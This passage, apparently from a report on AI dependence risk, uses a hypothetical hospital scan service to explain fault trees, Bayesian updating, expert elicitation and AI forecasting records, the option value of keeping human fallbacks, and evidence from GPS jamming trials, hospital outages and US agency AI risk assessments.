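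For the scan service, the harm is that urgent scans go unread. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a criminal attack locks every copy of the images, and a 0.2 per cent chance of losing both software suppliers. The attack causes the harm by itself, because radiologists can't read images they can't open. Losing the suppliers causes it only if the staff cannot cope, which has a 10 per cent chance. The total is therefore 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12 per cent a year. An analyst who grouped both events as "software unavailable" might multiply their combined probability by 10 per cent and get 0.03 per cent, a quarter of the correct figure. Engineers use the term minimal cut set for a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the harm. A cut set with only one item deserves attention first, because no safeguard would prevent the harm once that failure occurs.

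The analyst needs to know every important way the parts can fail and how often each failure happens. That is realistic for a power grid, which engineers can divide into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern neural network in this way, and that its behaviour may change with each new release. A hospital can still treat the whole network as a single item in its fault tree, but it then has to measure the failure rate in use, which is difficult if the network's errors look like good answers.

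### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain things with arrows from causes to effects. Each item has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The main attraction is that analysts can use new evidence about one item to revise the whole network.

Suppose the managers think there is a 30 per cent chance that their radiologists' skill has already eroded. The chance that the staff would fail to cope is 90 per cent if it has and 10 per cent if it has not. The overall chance that they would fail to cope is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34 per cent, which makes the yearly risk to urgent patients about 0.07 per cent.

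The managers now hold a rehearsal without the software. Staff with eroded skill would fail it 80 per cent of the time, and staff with sound skill 20 per cent, since anyone can have a bad day. If they fail, the chance that skill has eroded becomes

0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 per cent

and the yearly risk rises to about 0.12 per cent. If they pass, the chance of eroded skill falls to about 10 per cent and the yearly risk to about 0.04 per cent. One day's rehearsal has moved the estimate further than years of uneventful operation would.

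The tables grow quickly, however. An item with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues note that large networks are also hard to compute, and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent a cycle in which people who lose skill may delegate more and so lose more skill. The usual solution is to make a copy of the network for each year and link each copy to the next, so a thirty-year assessment needs thirty copies.

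### How yearly risks add up

A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, of at least one event in fifty years. But assessors rarely know the yearly risk that precisely. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent, the average is still 1 per cent. The fifty-year chance, however, is about 5 per cent in the first case and 62 per cent in the second, which averages to about 33 per cent.

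The probability of at least one disaster falls because a fifty-year history with two disasters counts only once towards it, and such histories are more common when the yearly risk is high. The lower probability is not reassuring if every disaster does damage, because the expected number of disasters is 0.5 with either calculation.

An assessor can learn little about which case is true from years without an event. The best estimate of the yearly risk falls only from 1 to 0.92 per cent after ten such years, and to about 0.6 per cent after fifty. Without a prior estimate, twenty such years are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

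Even a long record may describe conditions that no longer hold. If supplier A failed once in the past and the radiologists read the urgent scans by hand, the record shows no harm. If the same failure happened in twenty years' time, there might be nobody able to do so. Suppose the supplier fails in 0.2 per cent of years throughout a thirty-year period, while the chance that staff cannot cope with a failure climbs evenly from 10 to 90 per cent. The chance of at least one serious failure in that period is then about 3 per cent. An assessor who assumed that the first year's risk would last would calculate 0.6 per cent. A chart of outages would not show the rising risk, because the supplier's failure rate would stay the same.

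It makes sense to use old records only for the parts of the tree that have stayed the same. A count of past supplier failures may still be a fair guide to future ones, but the chance that staff can cope needs a new estimate every few years.

### What 272 experts estimated

When no records exist, assessors can use expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine experts' estimates. In the Delphi method, experts give their answers separately and anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading the reasons shows when experts disagreed only because someone misunderstood the question.

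In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. They emailed people from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and put up a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or at a participant's suggestion, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed two years' relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

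The experts considered the 24 kinds of risk in the AI Risk Repository but rated the severity only of those they claimed to know about. Among them, 111 claimed expertise in over-reliance and 127 in loss of human agency. Each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take extra measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and companies would take pragmatic, affordable ones.

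Without extra measures, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With extra measures, it stayed above 10 per cent for only five. Over-reliance and loss of agency were not among those five, but no risk fell below 5 per cent, so the average estimate for each of these two was between 5 and about 10 per cent.

Over-reliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but eighth when all the experts, whatever their speciality, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about vivid risks outside their own field, or care about things the severity scale leaves out. The panel thought health care was one of the sectors highly vulnerable to over-reliance.

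The experts typically rated severity around "substantial", a level that covers up to 99 deaths, but they disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. An average hides this disagreement. If 90 experts put the chance at 1 per cent and ten put it at 60, the average is 6.9 per cent, which matches neither group's estimate. The published confidence intervals don't show the disagreement either, because they describe how precisely the study measured the average. For dangerous AI capabilities, the risk with the highest average, the interval runs from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent around an average of 21.5, but individual answers can lie far outside it.

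Readers also cannot combine the averages into an overall probability of catastrophe. If each of the 24 catastrophes had a 5 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 71 per cent. If experts had the same few disasters in mind under several headings, the chance of at least one could be little more than 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

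The severity ranking depends heavily on the scoring. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page from the group behind the study, explains that expected severity is the average of the severity levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm therefore scores 3, the same as one with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. Most people would not think the two equally bad. The scale also leaves a gap between severe losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion. The $30 billion that O'Connor and colleagues estimated for a month without satellite navigation falls in that gap.

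The results are weak evidence about long-term dependence. The repository has no separate category for dependence without over-reliance, so the panel never rated it on its own. The ratings also cover only five years, a period Saeri and colleagues chose because a longer one would have made the answers much more uncertain. They acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a gradual social change. A hazard that takes a generation to develop could rank 20th over five years and much higher over thirty.

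The probabilities may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each panellist rated the risks they had chosen to study. Saeri and colleagues say that their panellists are specialists without a known record of accurate forecasts.

### Weighting experts by what they get right

The Delphi study gave every participant's answers equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed an alternative in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers the study's main questions and also a set of calibration questions whose answers the analysts already know. For the scan service, these might include how many days a particular hospital's outage lasted, or how many readers an agency supplied in a past emergency.

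For each question the expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance that it lies below the highest. Over many questions, the truth should fall into the four resulting gaps in known proportions. Here are two invented experts who have each answered ten questions:

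| Where the truth fell | Expected share | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest number | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| Between lowest and middle | 45% | 4 | 1 |
| Between middle and highest | 45% | 5 | 2 |
| Above the highest number | 5% | 0 | 3 |

To score them, the analyst compares each observed share *s* with its expected share *p* by calculating

I = sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

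over the four rows, where an empty row counts as zero. This is 0.07 for the cautious expert and 1.06 for the confident one. A standard statistical test (a chi-squared test on 2 × the number of questions × *I*) then gives the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. That chance is the calibration score, and here it is 0.68 for the cautious expert and 0.0001 for the confident one.

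Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by a second score for how narrow the ranges are. Even if the confident expert scored twice as high for narrowness as the cautious expert, her weight would be only 0.0002, compared with 0.68 for the cautious expert. Analysts usually set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

Researchers disputed for some time whether weighted answers beat a simple average on new questions. Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the weights looked better than they were because analysts had tested them on the same questions they used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with tests on questions that had not been used to set the weights, and the weighted answers did better in most of the studies they examined.

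Cooke's method suits parts of the scan service's event tree, such as the length of outages or the speed of hiring, because past cases can supply calibration questions. Such questions are much harder to find for the effects of twenty years of delegation on a profession. An expert who knows a lot about recent outages may have no special insight into what radiologists will be like in 2050.

### How forecasters have done on AI

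The Forecasting Research Institute runs forecasting tournaments and checks the results. Its 2022 tournament included AI specialists and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records on short-term questions about world events. The superforecasters on average gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

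The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, reported that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If the same experts also underestimate how fast organisations hand work to machines, their estimates of dependence will be too low. Underestimating progress doesn't necessarily mean underestimating adoption, since a hospital may take ten years to adopt software that passed every test in the first year.

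Forecasters' track records are much less informative about catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The institute later compared these estimates with the forecasters' accuracy on questions that had been settled and found no clear link. Accuracy over the last three years is therefore weak evidence of whose estimates for the rest of the century are right.

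Skill at forecasting one year ahead may not carry over to thirty for several reasons. One is that small errors in a yearly rate compound. If a forecaster expects the number of working scan readers to fall by 2 per cent a year when it will really fall by 5, then after a year she expects 98 of every 100 to remain and 95 do. A short-term test can hardly distinguish her from someone who had the rate right. After thirty years she expects 55 to remain and only 21 do.

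Short-term forecasters can also do well by assuming that little will change, which is usually true over a year. And they learn from frequent feedback, whereas someone who makes thirty-year forecasts might see the results of one batch in a career. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters for artificial general intelligence, assuming that it arrives this century. The two dates are close, but it may be decades before anyone can tell whether they are right.

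The few tests of long-range forecasting have had mixed results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So skill at long-range forecasting is possible on some subjects. Nobody has run a comparable test of forecasts about lost skills or about institutions that came to depend on machines.

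### Whether a number helps

One reason to state probabilities in numbers is that words are vague. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, a disagreement they hadn't noticed. Sweden's vulnerability committee, which expected officials to judge most weaknesses in words, would have had the same problem.

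A numerical estimate is also easier to criticise, because anyone who doubts the 0.02 per cent for the scan service can object to a particular branch of the tree, for instance by pointing out that nobody has tested whether the radiologists can cope. Numbers also allow us to compare the effects of different changes. Halving supplier A's failure rate would halve the risk, while letting the radiologists' skill fade would multiply it by nine.

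But people tend to remember the number and forget how uncertain it was. Suppose each of the three probabilities in the event tree could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all three were wrong by that much in the same direction, the true risk could be as low as 0.0007 per cent or as high as 0.54 per cent. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, but the result is still uncertain by a factor of about seven each way. Quoting it as "0.02 per cent" therefore suggests more precision than anyone has. These ranges also hold only if the tree is complete, and the locked images showed that one omission can outweigh everything the tree includes.

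The Reactor Safety Study used fault and event trees to identify important weaknesses in reactors, but its overall probability estimates deserved little trust. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and that the panel could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments and made a small loss of coolant worse, which led to a partial meltdown. The study had identified small leaks and human error as large contributors to the risk.

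Estimating the probability of each branch often teaches an assessor more than the final figure does. This seems the best argument for doing the calculation, even if the figure is never shared.

How to present an estimate depends on how much is known. Suppliers have records of many day-long outages, so a single figure is reasonable for the chance of one. For a month's loss of both suppliers, a range better reflects the uncertainty. The factor of seven puts the scan service's yearly risk between about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 700, which may be enough to rank it against other hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend such ranges for risks without historical data.

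Under deep uncertainty, when experts disagree even about the mechanism, a probability band may be too wide to use or may rest on a model that half of them reject. Sienicki and Sienicki, who want a separate argument for every step in a pathway, decline to give any probability of human extinction from AI. Scenarios are better here, and they can still include numbers. The managers of the scan service don't have to agree on how likely their radiologists are to lose their skill by 2056. They can accept that the yearly risk would be about 0.02 per cent if the radiologists keep their skill and 0.18 per cent if they lose it. They can then check which scenario they are in by rehearsing without the software every few years.

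## Deciding which fallbacks to keep

The scan service can rehearse working without its software only while it still has people who can read scans. Dismissing those people saves money every year, but managers may be unable to replace them if the risk turns out to be higher than they thought. Managers who keep them can still dismiss them later, and a sound decision has to allow for that difference.

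### Why irreversibility changes the decision

The basic argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will later value it undeveloped. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, the two papers established that delaying can be worthwhile, even if it means some loss, when the future benefits are uncertain, the step is irreversible, and the decision-maker can expect to learn more. For example, a government can keep a forest now and still build on the land next year, but it can't fell the forest now and restore it next year.

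The same reasoning applies to human scan readers. To use invented figures, if a trained team costs £3 million a year and reduces the cost of an outage lasting several months from £400 million to £100 million, it saves £300 million per outage. The team breaks even if the yearly chance of such an outage is 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent.

Supplier A has a 2 per cent chance of a long outage in any year, and supplier B is on standby. The managers don't know the chance of losing both. They think it is 70 per cent likely that the two run on separate equipment, in which case B would fail in only a tenth of A's long outages, and the chance of losing both would be 0.2 per cent a year. If they both rely on some component that nobody has noticed, B would always fail with A, and the chance would be 2 per cent.

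A simple calculation uses the average chance, which is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.74 per cent. At that rate the team saves £2.22 million a year on average and costs £3 million. It loses £0.78 million a year, or £7.8 million over ten years, so the managers should disband it.

But suppose an inspection will establish in three years whether the suppliers share equipment, and that nobody could rebuild the team once it had gone. The managers could keep the team until then:

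1. For three years they lose an average of £0.78 million a year, or £2.34 million.
2. If the equipment is separate (70 per cent likely), they disband the team and neither gain nor lose anything after that.
3. If it is shared (30 per cent likely), they keep the team for the other seven years. It saves 0.02 × 300 = £6 million a year and costs £3 million, so they gain £21 million.
4. The expected result is −2.34 + 0.3 × 21 = +£3.96 million.

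Keeping the team for three years is therefore worth about £4 million more than disbanding it now. The £6.3 million from the third step is the option value, and the managers pay £2.34 million for it. If they discount future years at 5 per cent, the net gain falls to about £2.4 million.

Several changes would reverse the result:

- **A slow inspection.** Each extra year of waiting costs £1.68 million, so the managers should disband the team now if the answer will take more than about 5.4 years.
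- **A lower chance of shared equipment.** Below about 19 per cent, waiting costs more than it is worth.
- **A team they could rebuild.** If they could do so at once for less than £7.8 million, it would be better to disband now and rebuild if necessary. If rebuilding took two years, the limit would be £1.8 million.
- **An unreliable inspection.** It has to give the right answer at least 78 per cent of the time.
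- **Fading skill.** If the team could save only £150 million in an outage, it would merely break even when the chance was 2 per cent, and there would be nothing to gain by waiting.

Someone has to inspect the suppliers, because three years without an outage would lower the estimated chance that they share equipment only from 30 to about 29 per cent.

The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to keep or disband a team. Economists disagree about choices of degree, such as how many readers to keep. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning can sometimes justify a less flexible first step. Narain and colleagues, including Fisher, who was defending his own theory, reply that the usual case for flexibility holds more widely than Epstein's work suggested and that exceptions are probably rare. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, when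 people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The disagreement matters little for a manager who must either close a training scheme or keep it open.

### How two governments gave up a fallback

The United States faced a similar choice over Loran-C, its ground-based radio navigation system. According to NIST, an independent team led by Bradford Parkinson, a principal designer of GPS, unanimously recommended in 2006 that the government complete an improved version, eLoran, and keep it as the national backup for 20 years. By 2010 the government had spent $160 million to partly modernise the stations, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*.

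The United States switched off its Loran-C navigation stations while officials were still assessing whether GPS needed a single national backup. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) justified this on the grounds that the assessment could continue without Loran-C running. That was true, but the country might need the stations if the assessment found that a backup was necessary. In 2018 Congress passed a law calling for a land-based backup for GPS timing, subject to funding, according to the official history *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*.

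Flying reported a pilots' association's estimate that five more years of Loran-C would have cost $190 million, or $38 million a year. Suppose Loran-C could have prevented a tenth of the $30.3 billion loss that O'Connor and colleagues estimated for a month without GPS. It would then have been worth keeping if the yearly chance of such a loss was above about 1.3 per cent. The tenth is an assumption and may be too high, because ships without a receiver couldn't have used the signal. No month-long loss of GPS has happened since the closure, so it has saved money so far. That doesn't settle whether it was wise, which depends on how likely such a loss was when the decision was made.

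Britain lost its version because of other countries' decisions. The British and Irish lighthouse authorities had run a prototype eLoran service since October 2014. Trinity House's *No. 27 of 2015* (2015), a notice to mariners, announced that the service would end on 31 December 2015 because transmitters in France and Norway were closing and ships could not fix their positions without them. Ten years later, the UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announced £71 million to begin work on a national eLoran system. A procurement notice on Find a Tender gives contract dates from April 2027 to December 2030, so Britain may have to wait 15 years for a replacement.

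The same break-even test applies to the new spending. *Resilient PNT* (2026), a slide deck from RNTF, includes official British slides that show funding of over £450 million for navigation and timing projects from 2025 to 2030, or roughly £90 million a year. If these projects prevented the whole £7.6 billion loss that Flytkjær and Sabri estimated for a week's outage, they would break even if the yearly chance of such an outage were about 1.2 per cent. If they prevented half the loss, the break-even chance would be 2.4 per cent.

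### Testing a plan against many futures

The managers of the scan service may not agree that separate equipment is 70 per cent likely. Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, lets analysts compare plans before anyone settles on probabilities. They use a model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

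The table shows each plan's gain over ten years in each of the two futures, in millions of pounds, compared with disbanding the team now. A plan's regret is how much less it gains than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Separate equipment | Shared equipment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disband now | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Keep the team for ten years | −24 | +30 | 24 |
| Keep it for three years, then decide | −7.2 | +30 | 7.2 |

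The third plan never does very badly, and the managers can see this without agreeing on a probability. To prefer it for its average result, they need only agree that shared equipment is at least 19 per cent likely.

Lempert and Groves (2010), in *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change for Water Management Agencies in the American West*, describe how analysts tested the 2005 long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water east of Los Angeles. In 120 of 200 possible futures, the plan cost more than a limit of $3.75 billion. It did worst when the climate became drier, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. Versions with more water-saving and regular reviews exceeded the limit in far fewer futures.

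This doesn't mean the original plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts chose the futures to cover a wide range, and some were much less likely than others. The results also depend on what the model includes. If a model of the scan service left out radiologists retiring, the analysts could run a million futures without finding one in which nobody was left to read scans.

### Setting the signals in advance

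*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to prepare plans that need to change as events unfold. Planners list the measures they could take, estimate the conditions under which each would stop being good enough, and map which measures could follow it. They then choose signals to monitor and decide in advance which readings will make them switch.

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from tidal flooding, works this way. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the flood walls, and reviews the plan fully every ten years. After the first full review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, but it can still wait until about 2040 to decide how to replace or improve the barrier itself.

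A signal has to come early enough for people to act on it. Suppose the scan service needs six readers for its urgent scans, loses one every two years and takes five years to train a replacement. In those five years it will lose two or three readers. If managers wait until six are left, the service will be short of readers for years, so they need to start training replacements when the number falls to nine. The service has ten today, so the next departure should be the signal.

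Nobody measures how well people work without machines unless managers arrange a test. Managers should also set the money aside and name the person who must act on the result, since a manager short of funds will easily find reasons to wait another year.

### Taking the machine away

The best way to find out whether a fallback works is to take the machine away for a while. Winner proposed this under the name "epistemological Luddism", and several industries now do it with safety precautions. Unlike researchers who study accidental outages, the organisers of these tests can decide beforehand what to measure.

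In April 2008 the General Lighthouse Authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland, working with a defence laboratory, jammed GPS off Flamborough Head in Yorkshire. *GPS Jamming and the Impact on Maritime Navigation* (Grant, Williams and colleagues, 2009) describes the trial, in which the ship *Pole Star* sailed back and forth through the beam of a jammer of about 1.5 watts. The crew knew GPS would fail and had set up the radar so they could steer by echoes from fixed points. They navigated safely but could not do work that needed precise positioning, such as placing buoys.

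The crew had trouble even with this warning. Alarms sounded on the bridge over about ten minutes as one system after another lost its position. The electronic chart froze, which frustrated some of the crew so much that somebody switched the screen off. Grant and colleagues were unsure whether an unwarned crew would have coped as well, because sailors no longer use the older methods every day.

The trial also exposed equipment problems that would have been hard to find in a paper review. Two ordinary marine receivers gave false positions and marked them as valid. One position was on land, 22 kilometres from the ship, and the highest reported speed was over 5,000 knots. A more expensive surveying receiver reported nothing, which was safer. A shore station that broadcasts GPS corrections had a backup for each of its two main units, but the jamming disabled all four.

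Some navigation lights use GPS time to flash together. Those that had synchronised before the jamming began stayed synchronised for more than an hour, while those that staff switched on during the jamming never synchronised. Testing only the first case would have made the lights seem safe. The ship's eLoran receiver worked throughout the jamming.

Port Technology (2019) notes that ships reacted differently to the same jamming, probably because their equipment differed. One ship's success is therefore weak evidence about a whole fleet. The General Lighthouse Authorities ran a second trial off Newcastle in December 2009 (*The Potential Effects of GPS Jamming on Marine Navigation*, 2013). Riviera's *Automatic back up for GPS demonstrated in jamming trial* describes a later demonstration in which the bridge systems switched to eLoran automatically and the crew could carry on as usual.

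Hospitals have learned most from losing electronic records unexpectedly, since their planned tests are usually mild. In one planned test, staff warned every department, then shut down the hospital's information system for about 90 minutes starting at 2 a.m. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports that the hospital had 1,936 inpatients, but staff issued only 22 prescriptions through the emergency system. Each took nearly 19 minutes on average. The test showed that the emergency system worked, but not whether it could handle a busy morning.

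Unplanned failures have been harder on staff. When a critical care unit in London had to move to paper charts, reviewers found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy record among 47 patients, according to a summary in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019). The summary doesn't give the unit's usual error rate, so we can't tell how many errors the failure caused. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described an incident while records were down. In 46 per cent of those, staff had no backup procedures or didn't follow them, which suggests that a written procedure is not enough.

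The evidence of the worst harm comes from cyberattacks. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies, one of which estimated that deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent while systems were down. If 30 in every 1,000 patients normally died, about 41 would die at the higher rate. In other studies, staff at a breast imaging unit could not read screening mammograms within the legal time limit, and cancer specialists had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. An attack can also disable telephones, laboratories and door locks, so these figures overstate the harm from losing records alone. For comparison, *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites a study in which patients exposed to record downtime spent 10 per cent longer in the operating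 room and 4 per cent longer in hospital after surgery.

Two cases are directly relevant to the scan service. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* describes a hospital that was cut off from its network after an attack in 2020. Its radiologists looked at images on the scanners' own screens, wrote reports on paper and stored images on discs. This fallback created extra work when the network returned, because staff had to transfer the images by hand and the radiologists had to dictate their reports again. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes another attack, after which trainee surgeons who were skilled with digital systems struggled with manual ones and senior surgeons had to teach them. That hospital might have managed much less well if the attack had happened after the senior surgeons retired.

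Aviation regulators recommend regular practice instead of occasional tests. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions and to include this in training. Six months later, an Asiana Airlines crew had to land at San Francisco without a guidance signal, which was out of service for building work. The weather was clear, but the pilots let the aircraft get too low and slow, partly because they had switched off its automatic speed control without realising. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three people died. Investigators found that the airline had encouraged full use of automation and recommended more manual flying.

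Guidance doesn't ensure that anyone practises. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had no adequate process for checking whether airlines were maintaining their pilots' manual skills. In 2022 the FAA issued fuller guidance, *Flightpath Management*, but it is advisory too.

The scan service can test unaided skill without putting patients at risk. On some unannounced mornings, radiologists would read scans without seeing the software's reports. The software would run in the background, and a colleague would compare the two sets of results before any report reached a doctor. This would measure the radiologists' speed and accuracy, but it wouldn't show whether the archive, the telephones or the agency readers would be available in a real outage. The service would therefore also need an occasional full drill, ideally with neighbouring hospitals.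 The drill should last long enough to show whether staff could stay within the service's impact tolerance.

### Comparing the fallbacks

Each kind of fallback protects against different harms and weakens in its own way.

| Fallback | Main cost | Harms it covers | How it decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Salaries and practice time | Outages, some hidden errors, loss of skill, some loss of influence | Skills fade, experts retire and nobody trains successors |
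| Second supplier | Standby fee and testing | Failure, price rises or withdrawal of the first supplier | The two merge or come to share equipment or data |
| Older equipment | Upkeep and spare parts | Failures that the new machine doesn't share with it | Parts run out, operators leave and partners close their end |
| Slower adoption | Benefits that come later | All four kinds of harm, in part | Protection ends once adoption is complete |

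*The Impact of GPS Jamming on the Safety of Navigation* (Basker, Grant and colleagues, 2008) also distinguishes fallbacks by how much users have to change what they do. A crew can carry on as before with eLoran or a second set of satellites, but has to navigate differently with radar or buoys. The first kind is easier to use in an emergency, but people who rely on it get no practice in working without automatic positioning.

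Slower adoption also produces useful information. If half the hospitals in a region waited five years before using scan software, researchers could compare their radiologists with those at the other hospitals. But the delay could do serious harm. Suppose the software misses 50 of every 1,000 tumours and radiologists miss 80. If the waiting hospitals see 500 tumours a year, they will miss 15 more each year than they would have with the software.

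Fallbacks also partly duplicate one another, so their combined benefit is less than the sum of their separate benefits. The next table shows the average yearly cost of fallbacks and long outages together, in millions of pounds. It uses the earlier figures for the scan service and a price of £2 million a year for the standby contract with supplier B.

| Fallbacks | Separate equipment | Shared equipment |
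|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Supplier B | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Human team | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Both | 5.2 | 7.0 |

If the suppliers are independent, B alone is the cheapest choice. If they aren't, B alone is worse than no fallback, because the service would pay for a contract that never helped. The human team costs the same in both cases, which makes it attractive when nobody knows how closely the suppliers are linked. Keeping both is never the cheapest choice in this table, though it could be if the managers also counted the errors the team would notice on ordinary days.

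### The case against keeping them

The most common objection is cost. The £3 million for scan readers could instead pay for more scanners, or for making the software less likely to fail. The old method may also have been less reliable than people remember. A senior doctor in Norway, interviewed for *No paper, but the same routines*, estimated that he could find a patient's paper record at night only 80 to 90 per cent of the time. He thought only one or two per cent of the information was missing with electronic records, even allowing for breakdowns. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a hospital could lose more from going back to paper than from occasional outages.

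Practice can also harm patients if people do worse than the machine. Suppose radiologists read a fifth of all scans unaided to stay in practice. If 1,000 patients a year have a tumour, the radiologists will read the scans of 200 of them and miss 16 tumours, six more than the software would have missed. If practised readers would prevent 300 missed or late diagnoses in a long outage, the practice prevents as much harm as it causes when the yearly chance of such an outage is 2 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, it causes ten times as much harm as it prevents. Reading a fifth of scans may also be too little to maintain skill, since the simulated people in Park and colleagues' model lost most of theirs even with that much practice.

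Running the software afterwards as a check would avoid most of this harm, though it would add some cost, and radiologists who know a check is coming might search less carefully. The objection is therefore much stronger where nobody can check the work in time, as when a pilot lands by hand in a strong crosswind. Pilots can practise the hardest manoeuvres in a simulator, but many other jobs have no good simulator.

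A fallback can also give false reassurance. Managers who believe that supplier B will take over may dismiss the radiologists, sign a longer contract with supplier A and promise doctors faster results. If B then fails too, the service will be worse off than if it had never had a standby contract, because its managers would have been more careful without one. The lighthouse authorities' duplicate units and the hospitals' unused procedures are signs that such mistakes are easy to make.

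None of these objections is a reason to give up every fallback, but they count against keeping one that nobody tests. An untested fallback costs money and may encourage people to take more risks, and nobody knows how much protection it gives. If the managers won't pay for regular tests of the human team, they would do better to disband it openly and spend the money on making an outage less likely.

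## Why the field is still immature

Managers need risk estimates to compare fallbacks properly, but few organisations have made them for AI. A set of US government assessments shows how far such work usually gets.

### What American agencies left out

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and health care, to assess the risks of using AI in these systems. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked them against six criteria taken from federal guidance.

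| Criterion | Fully met, out of 17 | Where the others fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | Two were incomplete |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None fell short |
| Identify potential risks, including how likely they are | 0 | Only one gave any likelihoods |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 | One identified none |
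| Match those measures to the risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

The agencies could list uses of AI and possible remedies, but officials could not have told from the assessments which remedy to fund first.

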